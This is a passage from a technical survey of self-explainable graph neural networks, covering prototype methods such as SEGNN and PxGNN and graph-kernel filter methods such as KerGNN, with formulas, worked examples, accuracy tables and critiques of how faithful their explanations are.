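|---|---|---|
| SEGNN | labelled nodes from the data, with matching edges | similarity to these nodes, and their labels |
| PxGNN | prototype graphs from a decoder | distances between the vectors of the input and of these graphs |
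| PGIB | a subgraph of the input, and prototypes | the vector of the subgraph, and the prototypes |
| GIP | a coarsened input, and prototype graphs | similarity between the two |
| TIF | a series of ever coarser versions of the input | the vector of the last version |
| Subgraph Concept Network | the input, divided into subgraphs | one score per subgraph |

### SEGNN: labelled nodes as evidence

SEGNN has no learned prototypes. To classify a node, it finds the K labelled nodes most similar to it and takes a weighted vote of their labels. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, compute the similarity between a target node $v_t$ and a labelled node $v_l$ from two parts:

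$$s(v_t, v_l) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(h_t, h_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j\, \mathrm{sim}(e_t^i, e_l^j)$$

The first part compares the vectors of the two nodes, $h_t$ and $h_l$. The second compares their surroundings by matching each of the $M$ edges within two steps of the target to the most similar edge around the labelled node, then averaging the similarity scores. An edge's vector $e$ is the average of the vectors of its two end nodes. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.5. The encoder passes each node's features through a small multi-layer network and then a single GCN layer. Dai and Wang keep it shallow because many rounds of message passing make node vectors alike and mix structure into a score that should compare only the nodes.

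The vote then weights each label by similarity:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{K} a_l\, y_l, \qquad a_l = \frac{\exp(s(v_t, v_l)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s(v_t, v_k)/\tau)}$$

Suppose K is 3 and $\tau$ is 1, the value Dai and Wang use. Two nodes with the label "house" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a node with the label "base" has 0.2. The weights are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so "house" gets a probability of 79% and "base" still gets 21% despite its node's low similarity.

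In practice the vote is much larger, because Dai and Wang chose K from 25, 40 and 50. One of their datasets, Cora, is a network of scientific papers linked by citations. Its usual training split has only 20 labelled papers per class, so even when K is 25, at least five of the "nearest" papers must belong to another class. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, no paper can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so a user who sees only the closest one or two papers sees a small part of the evidence.

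The edge matching is easy to show to a user by drawing both neighbourhoods and giving matching edges the same number. But it ignores how the edges fit together. Suppose the target is one of the two nodes that the hexagons share, and the labelled node is one of the two that link the pentagons. The target has seven edges within two steps, and each has an identical match, so the similarity is perfect. The labelled node has an eighth edge, which closes its pentagon, but the formula doesn't require a match for it. If the two nodes swap roles, this edge has no exact match and the score drops. A careful reader could spot the extra edge in the drawing, but not from the similarity score alone.

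During training, SEGNN compares each labelled node with similar nodes of the same class and with 20 random nodes of other classes, and learns to give it a higher similarity to those of its own class. Two further losses train the network to give each node and edge similar vectors across altered copies of the graph, in which a fifth of the attributes are hidden and a tenth of the edges replaced. Dai and Wang got good results with weights between 0.001 and 0.01 for these two losses. PIPNet's training does much the same for image patches.

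SEGNN is about as accurate as a GCN, a plain GNN, on three citation networks. It reaches 80.4% against the GCN's 80.8% on Cora, 73.8% against 71.9% on Citeseer, and 80.0% against 78.4% on Pubmed, which is larger. Each prediction takes more computation as the number of labelled nodes grows. With 140 labelled nodes and 50 edges around every node, one prediction takes 350,000 edge comparisons.

In one of their evaluations, Dai and Wang measured the plausibility of the explanations by having thirty annotators judge whether the retrieved neighbours resembled the target. SEGNN's average rating on Cora was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the nearest neighbours in a GCN's vectors. Dai and Wang write that 0 means "similar", but they treat high ratings as good, so that definition is probably a slip.

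A more informative test uses Syn-Cora, which contains noisy copies of 21 small graphs, so the correct edge matches are known. Nearest-neighbour voting with a GCN's vectors correctly classifies 94.8% of the nodes but correctly matches only 25.1% of the edges. SEGNN scores 97.7% and 81.1%. Vectors that predict labels very well can therefore be a poor guide to which parts of two graphs correspond. The size of SEGNN's lead may not hold on other data, because Dai and Wang made the copies by disturbing attributes and edges, as they also did to compute SEGNN's extra losses.

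SEGNN can also rank the edges around a node by how well they match edges around its K neighbours. On BA-Shapes this ranking finds the house edges with an AUC of 98.1, close to PGExplainer's 98.7.

### PxGNN: prototypes from a decoder

A labelled node is a single case, with all its accidental details. Dai and Wang (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, instead generate typical graphs for each class. Every prototype in PxGNN consists of one learned vector $\tilde h_i$ per node, and a decoder turns these vectors into node features and link strengths:

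$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i), \qquad \tilde{S}_{ij} = \sigma\big(W \cdot [\tilde{x}_i; \tilde{x}_j]\big)$$

The procedure is:

1. Train the encoder to classify the labelled graphs, and train the decoder to rebuild graphs from the encoder's node vectors.
2. Group the graph vectors of each class into clusters, and start one prototype from the real graph nearest to each cluster's centre.
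3. Decode each prototype. Keep a link of the starting graph if its strength exceeds 0.2, and add a new link only if its strength exceeds 0.8.
4. Encode the resulting graph, measure its distance to the input's vector, and let the nearest prototypes vote as in SEGNN.
5. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and the prototypes together, with a penalty on prototypes that move far from their starting vectors.

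PxGNN recomputes each prototype vector from its generated graph every time, so the prediction always uses a graph that someone can draw. This removes one weakness of ProtGNN, whose prototype vectors drift away from their drawings between projections. As in ProtGNN+, a drawing still omits the link strengths that the encoder receives. The decoder's node features are also continuous, so an "atom" may be partly carbon and partly nitrogen until someone rounds it.

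The formula for $\tilde S_{ij}$ limits which graphs the decoder can produce, because each strength before the sigmoid is a sum of one term for node $i$ and one for node $j$. If the links a–b and c–d both exceed 0.8, at least one of a–d and c–b must exceed it too. The decoder therefore can't add two separate new links without also connecting them. If all strengths lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the prototype has exactly the links of its starting graph, so much of its visible shape may come from one real training graph. Drawing the starting graph next to the finished prototype shows what training changed.

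The comparison with the input still takes place between vectors. The two hexagons and the two pentagons would match perfectly here as well.

Dai and Wang compared PxGNN with plain networks and other self-explainable ones. The entries are accuracy in percent, and SEGNN handles only node classification.

| Dataset | GCN | GIN | SEGNN | ProtGNN | PxGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
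| Pubmed | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 79.5 |
| MUTAG | 86.4 | 87.1 | – | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Graph-SST2 | 87.2 | 87.3 | – | 86.5 | 87.6 |

PxGNN matches or slightly beats the plain networks. It leads ProtGNN most clearly on the two citation networks, where Dai and Wang ran ProtGNN on each node's neighbourhood. On Graph-SST2 it leads by 1.1 points, which is less than ProtGNN's standard deviation of 2.4.

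The evaluation of the prototypes is less convincing. Dai and Wang gave them to a separately trained GNN and recorded its confidence in the intended class. On MUTAG, this was 94.5% for PxGNN's prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's. But ProtGNN's prototypes are small fragments, while PxGNN's start as whole graphs like those the GNN was trained on, so this measure favours PxGNN. Dai and Wang also grouped all graphs by their nearest prototype and measured how compact and well separated the groups were. PxGNN scored higher here too, at 0.75 against ProtGNN's 0.63 on MUTAG.

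Dai and Wang measured the distance between learned prototypes and the correct ones in cases where the correct ones are known. On BA-Shapes, the distance was 0.11 for PxGNN and 0.36 for SubgraphX, the better of two post-hoc methods. But these distances are between vectors from another trained network, so the test assumes that graphs with nearby vectors also look similar. Dai and Wang also show drawings in which PxGNN recovers the house, and these are better evidence of visible similarity than the distances.

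PxGNN's results also depend on the number of prototypes. As Dai and Wang increased it from two to six per class, accuracy rose and then levelled off. The separation between groups rose at first, but then fell because several prototypes came to represent the same pattern.

### Bottlenecks, coarsened graphs and concepts

PGIB, from Seo and colleagues, addresses ProtGNN's comparison between a small prototype and a whole input graph. It first selects a subgraph $G_{sub}$ of the input $G$ and compares only that with the prototypes $G_p$. Its objective is

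$$\min\ -I(Y; G_{sub}, G_p) + \beta\, I(G; G_{sub})$$

The first term rewards a subgraph and prototypes that are informative about the label $Y$, and the second penalises a subgraph that retains much of the input. A drawing of the subgraph is easier to compare with a prototype than a drawing of the full graph is. However, according to Liu and colleagues' study of class-level explanations, the classifier receives the subgraph's own vector along with the prototypes, so it can bypass the prototypes.

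On MUTAG, Liu and colleagues measured 75.0% accuracy for PGIB, 78.0% for ProtGNN and 88.0% for GIN. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB reached 54.0%, against 99.6% for ProtGNN. Guessing gives 50%, so PGIB probably failed to train with the default settings they used.

GIP ("global interactive pattern", 2024) and TIF ("tree-like interpretable framework") both coarsen the input. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From GNNs to Trees*, introduce TIF and compare it with GIP. For TIF, a matrix $S$ holds the probability that each node belongs to each group, and the coarser graph has the features and links

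$$X' = S^\top Z, \qquad A' = S^\top A S$$

where $Z$ holds the node vectors and $A$ the links. In the house-and-tree graph, suppose $S$ puts the house in one group and the tree in another. The 15 nodes become two, with a link of strength 1 between them. The house's node also has a link to itself of strength 12, which is twice its number of edges. Two triangles with a common corner would give 12 as well, so the coarsened links no longer show whether the group was a house.

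GIP coarsens the graph once and matches the result with learned prototype graphs, while TIF coarsens it several times. At each level, TIF makes a few slightly different versions of $S$, and a small network called a router picks one of the resulting graphs to pass on. The chosen graphs form a path, which serves as the explanation, and the classifier uses the last graph on it.

Anyone who rebuilds TIF should check the signs in its loss. Yang and colleagues want the versions at each level to differ and the paths to vary, but their printed formulas add the squared differences between versions and the entropy of the router's choices to the loss. If the weights on these terms are positive, minimising the loss makes the versions more alike and the choices less varied.

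The accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs. PROTEINS and D&D contain proteins, which the model classifies as enzymes or non-enzymes. GraphCycle contains groups of densely linked nodes that either form a ring or don't.

| Dataset | GCN | ProtGNN | GIP | TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 71.8 | 80.3 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| PROTEINS | 78.9 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| D&D | 76.2 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
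| GraphCycle | 79.5 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

TIF leads in all four rows, but the GCN's 71.8% on MUTAG is almost 15 points below the figure Dai and Wang report for the same kind of network. GraphCycle is the best case for coarsening, because its graphs have about 300 nodes and no small subgraph could show the ring.

Yang and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by a trained GNN's confidence in the right class, as Dai and Wang did for PxGNN. On MUTAG, GIP scores 90.1, TIF 88.2 and ProtGNN 71.2. They also used a graph kernel to compare explanations with the known structure of two synthetic datasets, and TIF came closer than most other methods. This test is more relevant to what a reader sees because the kernel compares the graphs themselves.

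Subgraph Concept Networks, from Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, also assign nodes to groups but keep the original graph visible. The network processes the graph once per group, with extra weight on that group's nodes, and condenses each group $k$ into a vector and then into a single score:

$$h_k = \frac{\sum_i h_{ik}}{\sum_i c_{ik} + \varepsilon}, \qquad s_k = \Theta(h_k)$$

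Here $c_{ik}$ is how strongly node $i$ belongs to group $k$, $h_{ik}$ is the node's vector weighted by that strength, and $\Theta$ is a small network with outputs between 0 and 1. The label depends only on these scores. The network finds "concepts", which are recurring patterns among nodes, groups or whole graphs, by turning each vector into a short code.

The network reaches 80.5% on Mutagenicity, compared with 78.8% for a simpler concept network with mean pooling and 78.4% for GIP. It reaches 89.5% on Grid-House, compared with 100% for GIP. A Grid-House graph is labelled positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both. Magister and colleagues give no figures for ProtGNN.

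They tested the explanations by training a decision tree to predict the label from the concepts. With the group concepts alone, the tree reaches 61.6% accuracy on a dataset in which half of the graphs contain a grid. Adding the scores raises this to 97.6%. Most of the information about the label is therefore in the scores, which are hard to read. In one example, the green house that determines the label gets the lowest score, 0.03, because training does not tie high scores to importance.

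### Whether prototypes stand for a class

A readable prototype is useful as a model-level explanation only if it represents its class. Liu and colleagues tested this for ProtGNN and PGIB, comparing them with their own method, GraphOracle, which learns how strongly each class depends on subgraphs taken from random walks. They ranked the prototypes by how much their weights differ between classes, switched off the similarity scores of the top half, and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

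| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.9 | −0.3 | 32.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.0 | 4.1 | 20.9 |
| BACE | 12.8 | 5.5 | 26.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 7.7 | −0.2 | 26.6 |

BACE contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit a human enzyme. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither ProtGNN nor PGIB gives faithful class-level explanations. This is plausible for PGIB, because its classifier also receives the subgraph's vector. However, the BA-2Motifs result comes from a model that had learned almost nothing.

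ProtGNN's results could also mean that several of its prototypes duplicate each other. On Mutagenicity, keeping only the top half of the prototypes lowers the probability by just 0.1 points, so either half supports nearly the same prediction. Duplication would explain this, since each half would be sufficient but not necessary. A test that removes one half can't distinguish duplicate prototypes from irrelevant ones. Removing all the prototypes of one class would be more informative.

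The test also does not evaluate the drawings, because it masks similarity scores and not parts of the input. To assess the drawings, Liu and colleagues looked at the four most heavily weighted prototypes per class on BA-2Motifs. One of ProtGNN's prototypes contained the house along with some background, and none showed the cycle, although the model classified 99.6% of the test graphs correctly. A network can reach this accuracy by recognising houses and treating everything else as a cycle, but a reader would learn little about the cycle class from its prototypes.

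Their criticism of the MUTAG prototypes is weaker. They fault PGIB for linking NO₂ to non-mutagenic molecules, but the non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG also contain NO₂.

### Choosing what to show

For small graphs whose details matter, such as molecules, real training examples are the safest choice because a chemist can look the molecule up and knows that it exists. SEGNN's matching edges also help the reader see what two cases have in common, which ProtGNN's drawings don't show. However, an example may be confidential. Dai and Wang mention credit approval as an application, where a "similar labelled node" would be another customer.

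Generated graphs can leave out details peculiar to one case and avoid showing a customer's record directly, although PxGNN's prototypes start from real graphs and may stay close to them. Generated graphs suit domains with simple rules for what counts as a valid graph, because software can then reject errors such as a carbon atom with five bonds before anyone tries to interpret the graph.

Coarsened graphs are useful when the label depends on how large groups of nodes are arranged, as in GraphCycle. They save the reader little effort on a molecule of 18 atoms and can hide the ring or side group that matters.

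With any of these, a builder can directly measure the gap between learned and visible similarity by taking pairs of graphs that the model rates as close and counting the edge additions and removals needed to turn one into the other. If these pairs are no more alike than random pairs from the same class, the drawings will mislead readers, however realistic they look. Graph filters avoid this problem by using a graph kernel to compare small, visible graphs with the input.

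## Using small trainable graphs as filters

Prototype networks such as ProtGNN have to turn a vector into a drawing. *KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) introduced KerGNN, which avoids this step because its parameters, the graph filters, are already graphs. How much a reader can learn from a drawn filter depends on how the graph kernel measures similarity between the filter and a node's neighbourhood. KerGNN uses the random walk kernel, which counts the walks two graphs share.

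### Counting common walks

A walk is a sequence of nodes in which each node is linked to the next, and its length is the number of steps. Nodes can repeat, so going along an edge and back is a walk of length 2.

The kernel compares two graphs $G$ and $H$ through their direct product graph. Each node of the product graph is a pair made of one node from $G$ and one from $H$. Two pairs are linked if their members are linked in both graphs. A walk in the product graph therefore corresponds to a walk in $G$ and a walk of the same length in $H$. If $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of the product graph, with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere, the kernel is

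$$K(G,H) = \sum_{p=0}^{P} \lambda_p \sum_{i,j} \big[A_\times^{\,p}\big]_{ij}$$

The entry $[A_\times^{\,p}]_{ij}$ is the number of walks of length $p$ from pair $i$ to pair $j$. $P$ is the maximum walk length, and $\lambda_p$ is the weight given to walks of length $p$. In the classical version, which Kriege (2022) sets out in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Walking*, the product graph contains only pairs of nodes with the same label, so the kernel counts only walks with the same sequence of labels.

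An example is the comparison of a triangle with a three-node path, where all weights are 1 and $P$ is 2. Because all nodes have the same feature, the number of common walks of each length is the number of walks of that length in the triangle times the number in the path.

| Length | Walks in the triangle | Walks in the path | Triangle and path | Path and path | Triangle and triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
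| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 144 |
| Kernel value | | | 105 | 61 | 189 |

The path scores 105 with the triangle but 61 with a copy of itself, because the triangle has more walks. Raw kernel values rise with the size and density of both graphs, so they don't measure resemblance.

Dividing by $\sqrt{K(G,G)\,K(H,H)}$ corrects for this. Every graph then scores 1 with itself, and no other graph can score higher. The triangle and the path score $105/\sqrt{61 \cdot 189}$, or about 0.98. The order is now right, but a score this close to 1 makes two clearly different graphs look nearly identical.

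Longer walks also tend to dominate the sum. When a triangle is compared with itself using walks up to length 5, the longest that Feng and colleagues tried, walks of length 5 contribute 9,216 of the total score of 12,285. *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel* (Lee, Zhao and Akoglu, 2024) addresses this by standardising the score at each length, with a trainable scale and shift, before adding the scores up.

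### Adding node features

Molecules have different types of atoms, and in the second layer of a network every node has a vector of real numbers. The kernel therefore has to handle partial matches. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020) solved this for an earlier network, RWGNN, in *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks*, and KerGNN uses the same solution. If the rows of $X_G$ and $X_H$ hold the node features, the matrix $S = X_G X_H^\top$ holds the inner product for every pair of nodes. Flattening $S$ gives a vector $s$ with one entry per node of the product graph, and walks of length $p$ contribute

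$$K_p(G,H) = s^\top A_\times^{\,p}\, s = \sum_{i,j} s_i\, s_j \big[A_\times^{\,p}\big]_{ij}$$

Software can avoid building the product graph by computing the same number as the sum of all entries of $(X_G X_H^\top) \odot \big(A_G^{\,p} X_G (A_H^{\,p} X_H)^\top\big)$, where $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication.

As Lee and colleagues point out, the formula compares the first nodes of two walks and their last nodes, but not the nodes in between. Suppose a filter is the chain carbon–nitrogen–carbon, each atom type has its own feature, and $P$ is 2. An identical chain in the input scores 33. The chain carbon–oxygen–carbon scores 20, and 16 of those points come from walks of length 2 that start and end at carbon but pass through nitrogen in one chain and oxygen in the other. If every atom along the walk had to match, the second chain would score only 4. Feng and colleagues also give a recursive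 formula that compares every node, but it isn't equivalent to the matrix version they use for the computation.

Lee and colleagues rewrite the kernel in a form that shows exactly how a filter $H$ affects it:

$$K_p(G,H) = \sum_{a,b} \big[X_G^\top A_G^{\,p} X_G\big]_{ab}\, \big[X_H^\top A_H^{\,p} X_H\big]_{ab}$$

With atom types as features, the entry for carbon and oxygen in the first matrix is the number of walks of length $p$ from a carbon to an oxygen atom. The kernel uses no other information about either graph, so two filters with the same matrices respond identically to every input, even if the filters look different. When the only feature is a constant, the matrix for each walk length is a single number.

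### The KerGNN layer

A KerGNN layer and the final readout work as follows:

1. For each node $v$, extract the subgraph $G_v$, which contains $v$, its neighbours and all edges among them. The radius can also be two or three steps.
2. Compute $K(G_v, H_i)$ for every filter $H_i$ of the layer. Each filter has a trainable adjacency matrix and a trainable feature vector for each of its nodes.
3. Use the results as the new feature vector of $v$, so that a layer with 32 filters gives each node 32 numbers.
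4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for each further layer, with new filters whose node vectors are as long as the output of the layer before.
5. Add up the node vectors of each layer, including the original input features, join these sums end to end, and pass the result to a small multi-layer classifier.

The kernel is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the filters together with the classifier. Feng and colleagues searched over 16 to 128 filters of 2 to 20 nodes each. They also capped each neighbourhood at 5 to 30 nodes, keeping the nearest ones.

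A neighbourhood can produce a high response without containing the filter's shape, as the house-and-tree graph shows. With a triangle filter and the settings of the worked example, the roof node, whose neighbourhood is exactly a triangle, scores 189. A tree node with three neighbours scores 192, and one with four neighbours scores 303, although neither neighbourhood contains a triangle. Picking the highest response would therefore select a tree node instead of the triangle. Normalisation barely helps, because the tree node with three neighbours still scores 0.998.

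A variant called the deep random walk kernel adds a trainable weight for each pairing of a neighbourhood node with a filter node. If these weights depend on the order in which the software stores the input's nodes, renumbering a molecule's atoms could change the prediction.

### Separating a hexagon from two triangles

Feng and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that KerGNN can distinguish graphs that ordinary message passing cannot. The benchmark is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. To compare two graphs, the test gives every node a starting label, then repeatedly updates it based on the node's current label and the collection of its neighbours' labels. If the graphs ever have different numbers of nodes with a given label, they are different graphs. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. Xu and colleagues showed that message-passing networks can't distinguish any two graphs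 that 1-WL can't.

The standard example is a hexagon and two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each, so if all nodes start with the same label, their labels keep matching. KerGNN's subgraphs also contain the edges between neighbours. The subgraph around any node is a path of three nodes in the hexagon and a triangle in the other graph. A filter made of a single edge scores 26 with the path and 42 with the triangle, so summing over six nodes gives 156 for the hexagon and 252 for the two triangles.

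Feng and colleagues suggest a one-node filter for this example, but the node also needs a link to itself. Without that link, the filter has only a walk of length 0 and scores 3 in both cases.

The advantage comes from cutting the graph into neighbourhoods. When applied to whole graphs, the random walk kernel also fails to distinguish a hexagon from two triangles, because both have the same number of walks of every length. Kriege shows more generally that labels based on walks are weaker than Weisfeiler-Leman labels.

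With a radius of one step, KerGNN's advantage over 1-WL also depends on triangles. If a graph has none, every neighbourhood is a star, which holds no more information than the collection of neighbours that 1-WL uses. KerGNN therefore cannot distinguish the two hexagons of decalin from the two pentagons of bicyclopentyl when all nodes have the same feature. A radius of two steps separates them, because some neighbourhoods then contain a full pentagon. The radius is important for molecules because they rarely contain rings of three atoms.

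Theorem 1 in *KerGNNs* states that a network of this type separates every pair that 1-WL separates, and some others, under these conditions:

- It has enough layers.
- Its update and aggregation functions never give the same output for different inputs.
- Its readout never gives the same output for different collections of node vectors.

KerGNN doesn't clearly meet these conditions. Its readout sums node values, so it can't distinguish values of 1 and 3 from 2 and 2. A supporting lemma shows that some vector in the kernel's feature space would separate all neighbourhoods, but not that any small graph corresponds to that vector or that training would find it. The kernel also gives the same value when every input feature changes sign, because the features enter it twice and the signs cancel. The theorem therefore describes what such networks could do in principle, and only experiments can show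 what a trained KerGNN separates.

### Other networks with graph filters

| Model | Part of the input compared | Filters | Training of the filters | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWGNN | whole graph | weighted edges | gradient descent | multi-layer network |
| KerGNN | neighbourhood of each node | weighted edges | gradient descent | multi-layer network |
| GKNN | neighbourhood of each node | edges present or absent | random edits | multi-layer network |
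| GKConvIC | neighbourhood of each node | either kind | either method | linear layer |

RWGNN, the oldest of these, compares each filter with the whole input graph and keeps the score for each walk length as a separate feature. With 16 filters and three walk lengths, it describes a graph by 48 numbers. It has a single layer of filters and gives no values for individual nodes, so its responses don't show where in the graph a filter matched. *Geometric Random Walk Graph Neural Networks via Implicit Layers* extends RWGNN to walks of infinite length, although Kriege notes that earlier theory and experiments suggest little benefit from such walks. In RWGNN's own experiments, the version that uses only single edges was the most accurate of three on five of ten datasets, which also suggests that longer walks add little.

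*Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues, 2021) presents GKNN, whose filters have discrete node labels and edges that are either present or absent. GKNN can use any graph kernel, including ones that aren't differentiable, but gradient descent can't change the filters directly. Instead, training proposes a random edit that adds or removes an edge or changes a node label. It then recomputes the kernel and multiplies the change in each response by the gradient of the loss with respect to that response. If the sum of these products is zero or negative, the edit should not increase the loss, and GKNN keeps it. After each edit, GKNN retains only the largest connected part of the filter, so filters can shrink.

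Most graph kernels need discrete labels, but a GKNN layer outputs real numbers. So before the next layer, GKNN clusters the node vectors with k-means and uses each node's cluster number as its label. Cosmo and colleagues found that several filters could give similar responses at the same node, so they added a loss term that encourages the filters to respond at different nodes.

In all three models, a multi-layer network converts the responses into a label, so a reader who understands every filter still doesn't know how the filters' responses combine to produce the label. Proszewska and Siddharth (2024) address this in *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification*. Their classifier GKConvIC standardises the responses, sets negative values to zero, pools them over the nodes and applies a single linear layer, so each pooled response contributes a fixed multiple of its value to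 each class's logit.

GKConvIC also assigns every filter to a class. The last layer's weights start at 1 between a filter and its own class and at −0.5 between a filter and each other class. A contrastive loss encourages at least one filter of the correct class to respond strongly somewhere in the graph and penalises responses from filters of other classes.

Proszewska and Siddharth tested four versions on BA-2motifs with two filters of five nodes each. The two full versions learned filters that resemble the cycle and the house. A version with a multi-layer network at the end and a version without the contrastive loss learned less suitable shapes. All four reached 98% to 100% accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the filters resemble the motifs.

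### Accuracy

Feng and colleagues compared KerGNN with other networks using ten-fold cross-validation. They tested on each fold in turn and set aside a tenth of the remaining graphs to choose the settings. They took GIN's figures from an earlier comparison that used the same splits. The entries are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | KerGNN, 1 layer | KerGNN, 3 layers | KerGNN, 2 layers, deep kernel | RWGNN | GIN |
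|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| REDDIT-B | 81.5 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| COLLAB | 70.5 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 75.6 |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| ENZYMES | 62.1 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| IMDB-B | 74.4 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds labelled by their activity against tumour cells, and REDDIT-B contains 2,000 online discussions with an average of 430 users each. The most readable version, which has one layer and the plain kernel, is respectively 5.7 and 8.4 points less accurate than GIN on these datasets. The deep kernel adds 6.5 and 7.5 points to the plain two-layer version's 76.3% and 82.0%, enough to beat GIN on NCI1 and close the gap on REDDIT-B. But a drawing of a filter leaves out the deep kernel's pair weights, so the reader can't see the parameters that produce much of this accuracy.

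KerGNN does better on smaller datasets. Its one-layer version is its best on ENZYMES and IMDB-B, where it leads GIN by about 3 points. The standard deviations across folds are 4 to 6 points, so these leads are uncertain. No version is best on every dataset, so choosing the highest figure in each row would overstate the performance a builder can expect from KerGNN.

Fixed graph kernels are still competitive. Using the same protocol, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis measured 84.8% accuracy on NCI1 for a Weisfeiler-Leman kernel with a support vector machine, which is higher than any version of KerGNN reached. Feng and colleagues measured 79.5% for the same kind of kernel, so its settings matter a lot.

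Lee and colleagues reran KerGNN with five folds and their own standardisation of the scores. They obtained 71.6% on NCI1 and 77.2% on a Reddit dataset, both lower than even the original one-layer results. Using five folds leaves 72% of the graphs for training instead of 81%, which probably explains only part of the difference. Replacing the kernel with one that matches every node along a walk raised these figures to 72.3% and 77.5%.

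GKNN does well on small molecular datasets, but in Cosmo and colleagues' comparison it scored only 71.5% on NCI1, while GIN scored 78.6%. They attribute this to the 37 atom labels in NCI1, which make the random search harder. The differentiable version of GKConvIC is within 3.1 points of the one-layer KerGNN on four of five datasets but trails it by 7.7 points on COLLAB, where it scores 62.8%. The discrete version scores 22.1% on ENZYMES, where random guessing among the six classes would score about 17%.

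### Running cost

A message-passing layer takes time proportional to the number of edges, which is at most about $n^2$ for a graph of $n$ nodes. KerGNN has to process a subgraph for every node. For a node with $n_v$ neighbours and $m_v$ edges in its subgraph, Feng and colleagues give the cost as

$$O\big(P d\,(d'\, n_F (n_F + n_v + 1) + m_v)\big)$$

where $n_F$ is the number of nodes in a filter, $d$ is the number of input features per node and $d'$ is the number of filters. Over the whole graph, this adds up to between $n^2$ and $n^3$, and the upper limit applies when every node is linked to every other. The cap on subgraph size keeps the actual cost lower, but it discards information at nodes with many neighbours. In a Reddit discussion, one user may have exchanged replies with hundreds of others, and at most 30 nodes remain. This may be one reason why the plain KerGNN falls behind RWGNN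 there.

Feng and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on the same graphics card, using filters of six nodes and subgraphs of at most ten. On NCI1, KerGNN took 0.45 seconds with one layer and 0.88 with three, while GIN took 0.44. On DD, a dataset of proteins with 284 nodes on average, KerGNN took 0.73 seconds with one layer and 2.75 with three, while GIN took 0.34 and GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, took 0.14. Their summary that KerGNN matches or beats the fastest alternative is therefore too favourable, but KerGNN is much faster than the higher-order networks that also go beyond 1-WL, one of which took 19.8 seconds on NCI1.

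GKNN is much slower. On a single processor core, a pass through NCI1 took 217 seconds on average, and training one model took 21 hours. Cosmo and colleagues note that few graph kernels have versions that run on GPUs. The slow training is a serious obstacle to searching over many settings.

### Reading a filter

To draw a trained filter, Feng and colleagues extract its adjacency matrix and apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. They then draw the remaining edges and size each node by its relative importance. ReLU removes only negative weights, so an edge with weight 0.01 remains along with an edge with weight 1. RWGNN also applies ReLU inside the model, which is safer because the drawing can otherwise omit negative edges that affected the response.

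A stricter threshold can mislead in a different way, by making equivalent filters look different. Suppose two filters each have six nodes, all with the same features. One is a hexagon whose edges have weight 1, and the other links every pair of nodes with weight 0.4. The weights at each node add up to 2 in both filters, so the random walk kernel gives the same response for both on any given input. If the drawing shows only edges above 0.5, the first filter looks like a ring and the second like six unconnected nodes. A filter made of two separate triangles with edges of weight 1 would also give the same response.

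Most of the filters drawn for MUTAG contain rings, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that carbon rings matter for mutagenicity. But every molecule in MUTAG is aromatic or heteroaromatic, so both classes have rings, and the filters may just reflect what the molecules have in common. If the model used a radius of one step, it never compared these filters with a ring, because an atom in a six-membered ring and its immediate neighbours form only a path or a star.

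Feng and colleagues also colour the atoms of each molecule by their values after the KerGNN layers. Carbon atoms where two rings meet come out as most important, followed by carbons attached to a group such as NO₂, then other ring carbons. Atoms within the group are less important than those in the rings. A filter with no information about rings or mutagenicity can produce the same order. Take two linked carbon atoms as the filter, with $P = 2$ and a radius of one step:

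| Atom in the input | Response |
|---|---|
| carbon where two rings meet | 44 |
| ring carbon attached to NO₂ | 28 |
| other ring carbon | 26 |
| nitrogen of NO₂ | 4 |
| oxygen of NO₂ | 0 |

The response mostly reflects the number of carbon atoms nearby, so a high value at an atom is weak evidence that the atom influenced the predicted class. Comparing the values with those from a plain filter of this kind would show how much the trained filters add.

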